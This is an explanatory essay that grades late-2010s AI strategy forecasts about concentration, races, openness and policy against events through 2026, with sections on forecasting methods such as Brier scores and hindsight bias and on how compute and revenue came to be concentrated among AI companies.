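# Late-2010s claims about AI strategy, graded against later events

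## What early AI strategy writing was and who wrote it

AI strategy is the study of how states, companies and researchers will or should act as artificial intelligence becomes more powerful. It took shape as a small field between about 2016 and 2019. Most people in it worked at one institute in Oxford, at a few American universities and security think tanks, or at companies building AI systems. They wrote about who would control advanced AI, what governments would do, whether countries would race to build it, whether research would stay open and how policy would develop. Some of them made predictions, many of which can be checked against events up to December 2026.

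The field never settled on a name. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, said in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that his community had historically used "AI strategy", but that "AI governance" or "AI politics" would also do. AI safety researchers worked on the technical problem of building systems that reliably do what people want. Dafoe thought strategy was about two years behind AI safety, probably because AI researchers had noticed the dangers before social scientists and officials did.

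### What AI could do at the time

The best-known AI result of the time was AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go, in March 2016. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, built the program. The investor Ian Hogarth wrote in *AI Nationalism* (2018) that sixty million people watched live. For years, Dafoe had ended conversations about AI by reassuring friends that machines still lost to people at Go. After AlphaGo, he dropped his plan to wait for tenure before working on AI and wrote to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford.

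Bostrom's (2017) slides, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, used Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo to show how badly an expert can forecast. After seeing the program's October 2015 games against a weaker professional, Lee expected to win by "a near landslide". Later he was confident of winning "at least this time", and once he began losing he was in shock. The strategy writers had a harder task than Lee, who was judging a single program in the game he knew best, because they were trying to foresee both the technology and the politics.

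Outside games, AI was still limited. Dafoe's research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), described systems that were vastly superhuman at some games and near human level at translating and at recognizing faces, yet unable to answer Winograd schemas, short puzzles that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Language models, which learn to predict text and can therefore write it, entered the discussion mostly after OpenAI announced one in February 2019. So these writers were reasoning from Go programs and image classifiers to what they called transformative AI, which Dafoe defined as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power".

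Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Dafoe listed it with talent, data, insight and money as the plausible key inputs to progress, and Hogarth put it first among the resources a country would need. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. That term became common only later. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), wrote of "leading AI developers" and Dafoe of "a leading AI lab", while Hogarth listed seven companies: Google, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Hogarth's list is a different set because he ranked firms by what they earned from AI, and it omits OpenAI, then a nonprofit. A claim about "the AI companies" can therefore be graded differently depending on which companies its author meant.

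### Oxford and its funders

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford, was the center of the field. Nick Bostrom directed it, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had persuaded many readers that machines far more capable than people could be extremely dangerous. In 2016 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, listed a recommended grant of $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge center under Bostrom. Kumar (2016) reported in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* that the center was to develop policies for governments and industry leaders to enact.

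Dafoe's Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, developed within the institute. GovAI's 2019 annual report lists a core team of only seven researchers, plus sixteen affiliates and collaborators, though more than 250 people had applied for five fellowship places.

Bostrom published his 2017 article in *Global Policy*, a journal read by officials as well as academics, and called it a "preliminary analysis" of whether AI developers should share their work. Dafoe was addressing people deciding whether to join the field. In a talk at a 2017 conference for effective altruists, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, Dafoe (2017) called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy". The research agenda of August 2018 then set out the problems for people who took up that call.

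Daniel Dewey ran grants on advanced AI at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American grantmaker and the main funder of this work. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguished the risk that AI systems would not do what their operators wanted from "strategic risks", which arise from how powerful actors respond to the prospect of such systems. University machine learning departments already had people with the right skills for the technical problem, but Dewey could find no natural academic home for strategy and told the audience that his organization was "not really sure how to build this field". The lack of an academic home helps explain why so much of the literature consists of talks, blog posts, interviews and think tank papers, with few journal articles.

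### The security writers

American security specialists wrote for officials and legislators who wanted to know how AI would affect national power. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017) at Harvard's Belfer Center for the director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. They reasoned largely from earlier military technologies, including nuclear weapons and aircraft.

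Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote mainly for scholars. He saw many press articles but little systematic academic work on what AI meant for national security, and wrote *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) to try to fill that gap. He compared AI to "enabling" technologies such as electricity or the combustion engine, rather than a specific weapon. He considered only narrow AI, systems that do one deliberately limited task.

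The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a series for policymakers in the summer of 2018, beginning with a primer (2018). In *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), Horowitz, Allen, the CNAS researcher Paul Scharre and three colleagues cataloged uses of AI in fields from cybersecurity to diplomacy. Scharre also wrote *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, and *Killer Apps* (2019), in which he told officials that talk of an AI arms race misidentified the danger and added to it. Georgetown University joined in when it opened its Center for Security and Emerging Technology in January 2019 (Daniels and Chang, *National Power After AI*, 2021).

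Remco Zwetsloot, who later joined both GovAI and the Georgetown center, ran a two-week course at Yale in May 2018 and then compiled a syllabus for newcomers, *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (Zwetsloot 2018). The readings near the top include Allen and Chan, Horowitz, Scharre's book, three chapters of *Superintelligence*, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on criminal and hostile uses of AI. Zwetsloot warned that the readings were "heavily skewed towards a Western perspective". The claims that survive from this period, including those about China, have the same skew.

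### An investor and the laboratories

Ian Hogarth, a technology start-up investor living in Britain, posted his essay in June 2018 after spending nine months presenting versions of its argument to AI researchers, investors, politicians and officials. He wrote it partly to change British policy. He thought his government was getting AI wrong, and regretted that it had let Google buy DeepMind. Because the essay is advocacy as well as a forecast, the forecast is likely to lean toward a future that makes his advice look urgent.

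People at the laboratories also wrote about AI strategy, with inside knowledge and an obvious stake in it. OpenAI published a charter in 2018 setting out how it meant to behave as AI advanced. In 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, all at OpenAI, wrote *Why Responsible AI Development Needs Cooperation on Safety*, largely for other developers and the officials who might one day regulate them.

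These groups overlapped heavily. GovAI listed Brundage as a member of both GovAI and OpenAI. In his acknowledgments, Dafoe named Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, which helped fund Dafoe's center. Hogarth thanked Clark, and took much of his account of China from Jeffrey Ding of Oxford. Agreement between two of these texts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

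### Questions and predictions

Dafoe's agenda and Hogarth's essay appeared within three months of each other and cover much of the same ground, but they are very different kinds of text. Dafoe's paragraph on the possibility that governments would take control of AI research consists of nine questions, including what legal tools a state could use and how companies would react. Hogarth lists nine things a state can do, from paying for research to nationalizing companies, roughly in order of how common they had been, and says he expects much more activity at the drastic end of the list "over the next few years". His "central prediction" is that continued rapid progress in machine learning would produce a new kind of geopolitics, which he calls AI Nationalism.

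Hogarth's 2018 essay mainly sets out what he expected to happen. He hedges in places, explaining that he uses "arms race" mostly figuratively and that predicting nationalism is not the same as wanting it. Dafoe's agenda is mainly about what he wanted people to study, though it also makes some assertions, for instance that AI "seems very likely to increase inequality".

Dafoe's preface contains six disclaimers, including one headed "Not authoritative", in which he says that the document "covers topics beyond my expertise". He also cites a survey of AI researchers on when machines would outperform people at everything, but warns that the forecasts "should not be regarded as especially reliable". Bostrom was similarly cautious about openness. He thought it was typically impossible to answer that type of question definitively, and aimed only to introduce some considerations and suggest how much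 weight they deserved.

This caution limits what anyone can grade. A question makes no prediction, so later events cannot show it right or wrong. Statements that something is "plausible" or "could" happen are almost as hard to grade, because they can be true even if it never happens. That leaves the sentences in which a writer leaned one way, and a fair grader has to take their conditions into account. Dafoe, for example, writes that a few firms could capture most of the value from AI services if existing trends continue. In an appendix on forecasting, he asks for targets so well specified that judges will not later have to ask "what did you mean?" Few statements in the body of the agenda would pass that test, and he did not offer them as forecasts.

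Hogarth's essay contains more outright predictions than Dafoe's 53 pages, so Hogarth had more chances to be wrong. If few of Dafoe's claims turn out to be wrong, that will reflect his caution at least as much as his foresight.

### The five subjects

The checkable claims from these years fall under five subjects: concentration, government roles, races, openness and policy.

Concentration means how few companies would end up controlling advanced AI. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that AI services might be a natural global oligopoly, because serving one more customer costs almost nothing and customers supply data that improve the product and attract more customers. He worried that governments might respond by giving up on free trade to build national champions. Hogarth saw the same problem from Britain. All seven companies he identified as leaders had their headquarters in the United States or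 China, and he feared that other countries would lose the tax revenue they needed to support displaced workers.

Dafoe thought that the mere perception of AI's military or economic potential might shift leadership in the field from companies to states. Hogarth cited the precedents of nuclear technology and oil, in which governments had become main actors fairly quickly.

Writers on AI strategy worried most about races to develop AI, especially one between the United States and China. China had announced a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. If coming first brings a large enough reward, each competitor has a reason to skimp on safety. Dafoe added that belief in a race can be enough to start one. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. News media reported it worldwide as if it were policy, though Putin seems to have made it off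 the cuff while talking to students about their science projects.

Openness, the practice of publishing research, code or models freely, was common in 2017. Bostrom noted that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. He thought openness might keep a small group from monopolizing the benefits of AI, but worried that it would narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrived, leaving the leader no time for caution. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported that even people who worked on AI safety disagreed about openness.

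The fifth subject was whether governments would develop serious AI policy, for which these writers hoped to supply the ideas. Dafoe complained that leaders were asking for guidance while scholars paid the subject almost no attention. Dewey compared a world in which transformative AI came as a surprise with one in which professionals had already spent years working on the problem and criticizing each other's work. He thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second, but he did not assume there was plenty of time to build it, since he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10 percent.

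## How to grade a claim about AI strategy

A claim about the future can be graded if it is specific enough for later events to show it right or wrong. Grading it fairly means quoting it exactly, keeping its conditions, setting a date and a test, and recording what happened before judging it. Past attempts to judge AI forecasts went wrong when graders skipped a step.

### From a sentence to a grade

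People distort famous forecasts as they repeat them, so grading starts with finding the exact words. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many old predictions to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, which wanted to know whether AI's history of hype was a reason to discount new forecasts. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and the article was careless enough to call Alan Turing "Ronald", so the error may be the journalist's rather than Minsky's.

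The next step is to check the conditions attached to the claim. Herbert Simon, another founder, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People usually leave out the sentence's opening word, "Technologically", and Simon's further claim that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. He was still too optimistic about the machines, but he was forecasting a division of labor, not the end of human work.

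A claim also needs a date and a test. Simon said in 1957 that machines would match the range of the human mind "in a visible future", and in 1977 John McCarthy expected the necessary breakthroughs in "five to 500 years". Both forecasts are too vague about timing to be easily proved wrong. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978, which did not happen. His forecast is the most useful of the three to a grader because it named a year and can be checked.

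A forecast with a date can still be too vague to grade. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) cites a 1964 prediction that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. A 1980 forecast that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 is specific enough to grade.

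Writers on AI strategy seldom gave dates for their predictions. If an author did give a date, the grader uses it. If the timing is vague, as in Hogarth's "over the next few years", the grader has to choose a time span and state it. If the author gave no date, events up to December 2026 can still show whether the predicted change happened, but the grader can't call it late.

Muehlhauser found that he could barely check the outcomes of some precise forecasts. For a 1967 forecast of the American population aged 14 and over, two sources disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. Claims about AI strategy are harder to check because governments and companies keep secret much of what these writers cared about, including military projects and safety decisions inside laboratories.

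The last step is to grade direction, timing and mechanism separately: whether the change came, when it came, and whether it came for the stated reason. A 2018 forecast from the State of AI Report, an annual survey that ends with predictions for the next twelve months, shows why one grade is not enough. The report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this a miss in 2019, although by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls (State of AI Report, 2026). The forecast was right about direction but wrong about timing, and its mechanism can't be graded because it gave no reason.

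The State of AI Report also predicted that a major research institution would stop publishing key work "due to geopolitical concerns". Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which lists every past forecast with its verdict, counts this as a hit, citing a nonprofit's new policy of keeping its safety research private by default and OpenAI's decision to hold back its language model GPT-2. But OpenAI said it held GPT-2 back because people might misuse it, for example to write fake news. The prediction got the direction and timing right but the reason wrong, at least for OpenAI, so it is poor support for the claim that rivalry between countries makes laboratories secretive.

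### The grades and the kinds of reasoning

Direction, timing and mechanism each receive one of five grades:

- Held: events passed the test.
- Partly held: the claim was right in the main but missed something the author specified, such as the size of a change or who would bring it about.
- Failed: the date passed, or the opposite happened, and no reasonable reading of the words rescues the claim.
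- Not yet due: the author's date lies after December 2026. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, expected narrow AI to be the kind most likely to affect militaries "over the next two decades", which runs to 2038.
- Ungradeable: no outcome would settle the matter, or the evidence is out of reach.

Each claim also has a label for the kind of reasoning behind it, so that a later section can ask which kinds predicted best.

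| Kind of reasoning | What the forecast rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy with an earlier technology | AI will follow the path of something older | Many countries could compete in AI, as they did in steel and chemicals in the late 19th century |
| Extension of a measured trend | A line through past data will continue | Game scores will keep rising along the curve of the last few years |
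| Argument from incentives | People will do what pays | Companies will skimp on safety if the first to finish takes the prize |
| Formal model | Conclusions follow from explicit mathematical assumptions | A game in which rival teams trade caution for speed becomes riskier when more teams play |
| Reliance on a stated plan | An organization will do what it has announced | China will lead in AI by 2030 because its government has set that goal |
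| Expert judgment or survey | Informed people think so | Half of AI researchers expect a machine that can write a best-seller by 2049 |

One author can use several kinds of reasoning in a single article. Horowitz, for example, made the comparison with steel and also reported the survey result. When a claim rests on more than one kind, its label names the one the author relies on most.

### A sentence that cannot be graded

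On September 1, 2017, Putin told Russian students, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) quotes this English version from RT, a Russian state-funded broadcaster. The English wording depends on press reports because the opening remarks published in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) do not include the sentence.

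A grader who ignored the context of Putin's remark would be testing a threat he did not make. Some outlets reported that he meant Russia to take over the world with AI, but Meyer points out that he had also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and had promised that Russia would share its know-how if it led. Ifri (2020), the French Institute of International Relations, treats the remark as hyperbole.

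As a forecast, the sentence lacks almost all the details needed to test it. It is unclear who the leader might be. AIwire's *Putin* (2017), published the same day, presumed that he meant a company, a country or a region such as the European Union. It is also unclear what the leader must lead in, since the inventor of a technology may not make the best use of it. Horowitz's example is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918 and first used to launch spotter planes for battleships. The Japanese and American navies changed naval warfare by using it as a mobile airfield.

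"Ruler of the world" is harder still. It might mean the power to dictate to every other state, or only the largest economy and the strongest army, which the United States had before anyone trained a modern AI system. Putin's claim also holds only if the lead in AI lasts, so a grader must decide how long is enough. Putin gave no reason to think it would last. Horowitz thought that commercial AI might spread to many armed forces quickly and leave the first mover with little advantage, while AI built from secret military research might give a longer one.

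With all the gaps filled, the claim might read: "If companies from one country train the most capable AI models in every year from 2025 to 2030, that country's share of world output will be higher in 2035 than in 2025." People could check that in 2035, but it is a modest forecast about economic growth that Putin never made. A different grader could write a version about military power and reach the opposite verdict, so the original sentence can't be graded. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, gave years for his forecast that China would overtake the United States, so readers can check it.

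Putin came closer to a testable claim elsewhere in the talk. Fox Business' *Russia's Putin* reports his prediction that drones will fight future wars and that a side whose drones have been destroyed will have "no other choice but to surrender". This prediction includes an event to look for, but still no date.

### Probabilities and the Brier score

Words such as "likely" don't show how sure a forecaster is. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, an adviser wrote that the plan had a "fair chance". According to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, which retells the story from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work, the adviser meant 25 percent, but President Kennedy took the phrase as more encouraging.

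A numerical probability removes that ambiguity, but a single outcome cannot show that the probability was wrong. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* describes a forecast that gave a law a 25 percent chance of being upheld. The law was upheld and a columnist declared the forecast wrong, though things with a 25 percent chance happen one time in four. Likewise, neither outcome would refute Dewey's estimate of more than a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036.

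Judging probabilities therefore takes a batch of forecasts and a scoring rule. The usual one is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. Someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25, because p and o always differ by 0.5, and 0.5 squared is 0.25.

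Suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 90, 70 and 80 percent, and only the first two happen. If an event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.64, which average about 0.247. The forecaster was right about two of the three events, but the confident miss raised the average so much that it is barely better than the 0.25 from saying 50 percent each time.

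### Brundage's review of his own forecasts

Miles Brundage published about a dozen predictions of AI progress for 2017, each with a confidence level, and scored them a year later. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22, which he called better than chance, "but barely".

His best forecasts extended trends in existing data. He had plotted AI systems' scores on several dozen Atari games, with a professional tester's score set at 100 percent, and carried the curve forward. He gave an 80 percent chance that the median score would be between 300 and 500 percent by the end of 2017, and a 60 percent chance that it would be between 400 and 500. A system called Ape-X reached 434 percent. His forecast for the mean score, which also extended a trend, came true as well. The squared gaps between his probabilities and the outcomes average 0.12 across these three forecasts.

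Brundage did worse on speech recognition and on Montezuma's Revenge, an unusually hard Atari game. On both he had deferred to a few experts who were optimistic about AI. He also expected an impressive advance in transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another, largely because researchers were excited about it. All three forecasts failed, and their squared gaps average about 0.45. He also noticed that he had done better in areas he knew well, and that all his errors overestimated progress. The errors all ran in that direction partly because several of his forecasts set a minimum and no maximum, so he could not have underestimated progress on those.

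With so few forecasts, Brundage's score can change from a modest success to a modest failure depending on which ones are counted. He said he would leave out one forecast that depended on the failed one about transfer learning, but his published sum includes it. Without it, the score improves to 0.21. He also described two of his successes as "freebies", the forecasts that nobody would build human-level AI in 2017 and that no human would beat AlphaGo, though he thought the AlphaGo one was easy only in retrospect. Dropping those two as well leaves nine forecasts and a score of about 0.26, slightly worse than giving every forecast 50 percent.

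Brundage's Atari forecasts also show why a claim's mechanism should be graded separately. Ape-X used far more computing power than earlier systems. The best comparable result with the earlier level of computing power was 223 percent, well below his range. He marked the forecasts true because he had not specified the resources, but he warned that they might make progress in the methods look faster than it was.

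### The State of AI Report's record

The State of AI Report, which the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth started in 2018, had graded 69 of its own forecasts by the 2026 edition: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Counting only full hits gives a success rate of 33/69, or 48 percent. Giving half credit for partial hits raises it to (33 + 6.5)/69, or 57 percent. The gap is wider for the ten forecasts made in 2025, which produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, or 20 percent by the first method and 45 percent by the second.

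These percentages can't be compared with a Brier score because the forecasts came without probabilities. Being right 48 percent of the time would be bad for forecasters who were 90 percent sure but good for those who were 30 percent sure. The forecasters reasonably argue that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark, because most of their forecasts concern unusual events within twelve months. They did better on what companies would do (75 percent with half credit) than on geopolitics (38 percent), but the geopolitics figure covers only four forecasts.

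The forecasters grade themselves, and they work in investment, where a reputation for foresight is worth money. They publish a reason for each verdict, so outsiders can check them, and some of the verdicts look generous. They forecast that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations", meaning groups that work on making AI do what people intend. They counted this as a hit because Anthropic raised up to $4 billion, though Anthropic is a frontier developer. They also forecast that a large AI company would move into chips for running models. They say they never edit a forecast after publication, but according to their own list they "broadened" this one to "acquires or builds" in the 2024 edition, and they marked it a hit. Counting just these two as misses would lower the record to 45 percent, or 54 percent with half credit.

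Other forecasters have graded themselves much more generously. The futurist Ray Kurzweil credited himself with 127 correct predictions out of 147. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to judge 172 predictions from one of Kurzweil's books. Nine volunteers rated 42 percent of them true or weakly true, while a separate group gave those ratings to only 30 percent of the same predictions, so even independent grades can differ widely.

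### Traps

The most obvious mistake is to collect only the claims that people remember. A writer can then support either view of forecasting by choosing successes or failures. In 2016, Muehlhauser reviewed a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70 percent came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, and people whom one blogger had interviewed. The collectors had probably included what was easy for them to find. Skeptics may also be missing because scientists who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

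Hindsight is harder to avoid. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, gave 90 people short scenarios with two possible outcomes. People who did not know the result gave the actual outcome about a 50 percent chance, while those who had learned it gave about 59 percent, even though the researchers had told them to answer as if they did not know. When the researchers immediately asked again without showing the result, the estimate fell to about 49 percent, so asking the question differently can reduce the bias. Anyone grading late-2010s claims in 2026 already knows what happened. The best available protection is to base the test on the author's own words, as a reader in 2018 would have understood them.

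Later events cannot prove a "could" statement wrong. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock observed that pundits leave out the conditions, time frame and likelihood of their predictions, which protects their reputations when events surprise them. Careful scholars also say "could", but for better reasons. Horowitz wrote that military AI could spread rapidly, and also that it might prove hard to copy and so favor the leading powers. He was setting out possibilities for officials to prepare for, but one or the other was almost bound to happen, so he earns no credit as a forecaster for whichever did.

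A conditional claim can't be graded if its condition is never met. Brundage treated his forecast of how transfer learning would advance as ungradeable for this reason. Marking such a claim wrong ignores the condition and is unfair to the writer, but marking it right because nothing contradicted it is just as unfair to everyone else.

A warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a researcher predicts that competition will push companies to cut safety testing, and alarmed officials respond by making the tests compulsory. The forecast fails because people acted on it, and the researcher may have done more good than one whose gloomy forecast came true. But anyone whose pessimistic forecast failed could offer that excuse, so the grade stays at failed unless the author made the forecast conditional on nobody acting. The excuse is noted only where there is evidence that the warning changed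 a decision. Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Dafoe thought belief in a race could start one, in which case the people who predicted the race would share some responsibility for it.

Correctly predicting a very likely outcome should earn little credit. Armstrong's volunteers judged Kurzweil's prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting that most local roads would stay conventional. Graders could correct for this by comparing each forecast with a baseline, such as a simple extension of the trend or a poll of educated people at the time. Muehlhauser found that old forecasts rarely came with a baseline, and neither did the AI strategy literature. Holden Karnofsky, who reviewed the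 record of earlier futurists on his blog Cold Takes, admitted that there was no clear quantitative benchmark for "fine" or "bad" accuracy and that other readers could judge the same predictions differently.

### Which claims go into the tables

Each of the next six sections ends with a table that lists claims with their author, year, kind of reasoning and grades. The claims come from original texts that researchers, investors and officials wrote between about 2016 and 2019. A claim qualifies if its author leaned one way on a question that events can settle. The tables also include a few famous claims that fail this requirement, graded "ungradeable", because leaving them out would make the literature look more precise than it was.

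The sample is not random. It favors texts in English and texts that people still cite, and people are more likely to keep citing a writer who turned out strikingly right or wrong. It also favors bold authors such as Hogarth, and including or omitting his essay changes the totals more than changing any single grade would.

The share of claims that held also depends on how a grader selects and divides them. If ten of the twenty claims in a table held, the rate is 50 percent. Adding five safe predictions that came true raises it to 60 percent, while splitting one of the original failed claims into three connected ones lowers it from 50 to 45 percent. Neither change reflects a difference in events or in the authors' foresight. Totals across the tables are therefore rough, and the grade on a particular claim, with the author's words beside it, is better evidence than any percentage.

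## Whether a few companies would control AI

Arguments about concentration in AI often conflate four things that can be measured separately: how many companies train frontier models, who owns the compute, who earns the money, and which countries the companies come from. By late 2026 all four were concentrated, though in different companies or countries. Dafoe, Hogarth, Bostrom and the investor Kai-Fu Lee made claims in 2017 and 2018 that were more accurate on some of the four than on others.

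### Four kinds of concentration

The number of frontier developers depends on the definition. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, includes both the developers with the most compute and those that compete globally with less, such as the leading Chinese laboratories. Its *AI Chip Users* (2026) so far covers only the first group, which consists of five American developers. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each was using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, 0.6 million. DeepMind's plausible range is 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it is unclear who led.

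A different set of companies owns most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. The five leading laboratories together probably used less than half of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest serves cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that choose advertisements and posts on sites such as Instagram.

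OpenAI and Anthropic receive most of the revenue from generative AI, which produces text, code and images. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the two companies were together earning about $105 billion a year by August 2026. Estimates for the whole market run from $175 billion to nearly $200 billion, so their share is roughly 50 to 60 percent. The share is imprecise because the estimates come from different months, and because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its cut. Every other company that mainly develops AI models was earning less than $1 billion a year when last measured.

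It is too early to tell who will keep most of the profit from AI. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 loss at about $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026 the company had an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent on revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $1.8 billion. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the five big owners of compute were on course to spend more on buildings and equipment than their businesses brought in.

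The concentration is clearest by country. The five largest users and five largest owners of compute are all American. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Mistral in France, the best-known European developer, earns less than $1 billion.

### Dafoe's oligopoly and the loop behind it

Dafoe hedged his claim in the 2018 agenda. He wrote that economic success with AI "seems to exhibit" large returns to scale, and that if this persisted it "could" lead to an even more extreme international oligopoly. He had also used an "if" in an earlier talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, when he raised the possibility that AI industries were natural global monopolies. His reasons were that research is expensive, serving each extra customer costs little or nothing, and companies already in the market have an advantage.

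The last of these depends on his loop, in which better AI attracts customers, customers supply data, and the data improve the AI. Each step can now be checked against later events.

Better AI did attract customers quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, compared with at least $40 billion for OpenAI. You and Bye connect the jump to coding agents, programs that carry out software work on their own, which became good enough around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to customers who disliked several of its newer models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, though others said the slowdown was seasonal.

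Customers switch AI services readily, which makes a monopoly hard to sustain. ChatGPT's share of web visits to the leading AI services fell from 66 percent in July 2025 to 50 percent in March 2026, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower reported by Parameter, a financial news site. By then Google's Gemini had 22 percent and Anthropic's Claude 10 percent. Web visits leave out most business use, where Anthropic is strongest, so they probably understate how far OpenAI's early lead had shrunk.

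The second link, from customers to data, is plausible, but outsiders can't measure it because the companies don't publish how much they learn from their users. The third link, from data to better AI, looks weak. OpenAI serves about a billion people. If user data determined who had the best AI, OpenAI should have pulled further ahead each year. Instead, a rival with far fewer users overtook it in revenue.

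Bostrom had been more careful about data in 2017. He thought its importance was hard to assess because many important data sets were proprietary and many others were public. He also observed that a data set is often useful for one application but has many substitutes in general research. Later events fit that distinction. Records of what people click are valuable for choosing advertisements, and Google and Facebook had records that others lacked. A general-purpose language model learns mostly from text that several companies can collect.

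Dafoe was right about the cost of research but wrong about the cost of serving customers. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, nearly as much as its entire revenue. That year it also spent about $2.7 billion, or 60 cents for every dollar it earned, on the compute that answered customers' requests, and OpenAI used roughly half its compute the same way. Software companies like the ones Dafoe had in mind can add a million users for very little, but an AI company needs more chips to serve them.

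A different loop seems to have taken over, the one you and Bye describe, in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute produces better AI. Like Dafoe's, it favors large companies, but a newcomer can join it by raising money, whereas nobody can buy ten years of another company's user data. So Dafoe's oligopoly arrived, but only part of his explanation held up. He deserves modest credit for predicting the direction, because he said "could" and because a few companies already controlled search, social networks and online shopping when he wrote.

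### Hogarth's seven companies

Hogarth wrote that the seven companies on his list, from Google to Baidu, dominated the commercial gains from machine learning, and that only the United States and China "at present" had domestic champions, meaning global AI leaders headquartered there. Both statements describe 2018, and they count as forecasts only because he assumed in his advice to Britain that the situation would last unless governments acted.

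The list aged badly. It leaves out Microsoft and Oracle, which now own large shares of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI, which he praised as a step toward treating AI as a global public good. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, did not yet exist.

Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 shows how far a newcomer could get. On November 17, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $58 billion to $64 billion. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had reported that Anthropic might go public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, which no company had ever reached when listing on an American exchange.

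The offering is also evidence that a newcomer needs more money than almost any start-up could raise. Hogarth estimated that DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018 to manage without Google. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its shares were listed, nearly 300 times as much, and Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion.

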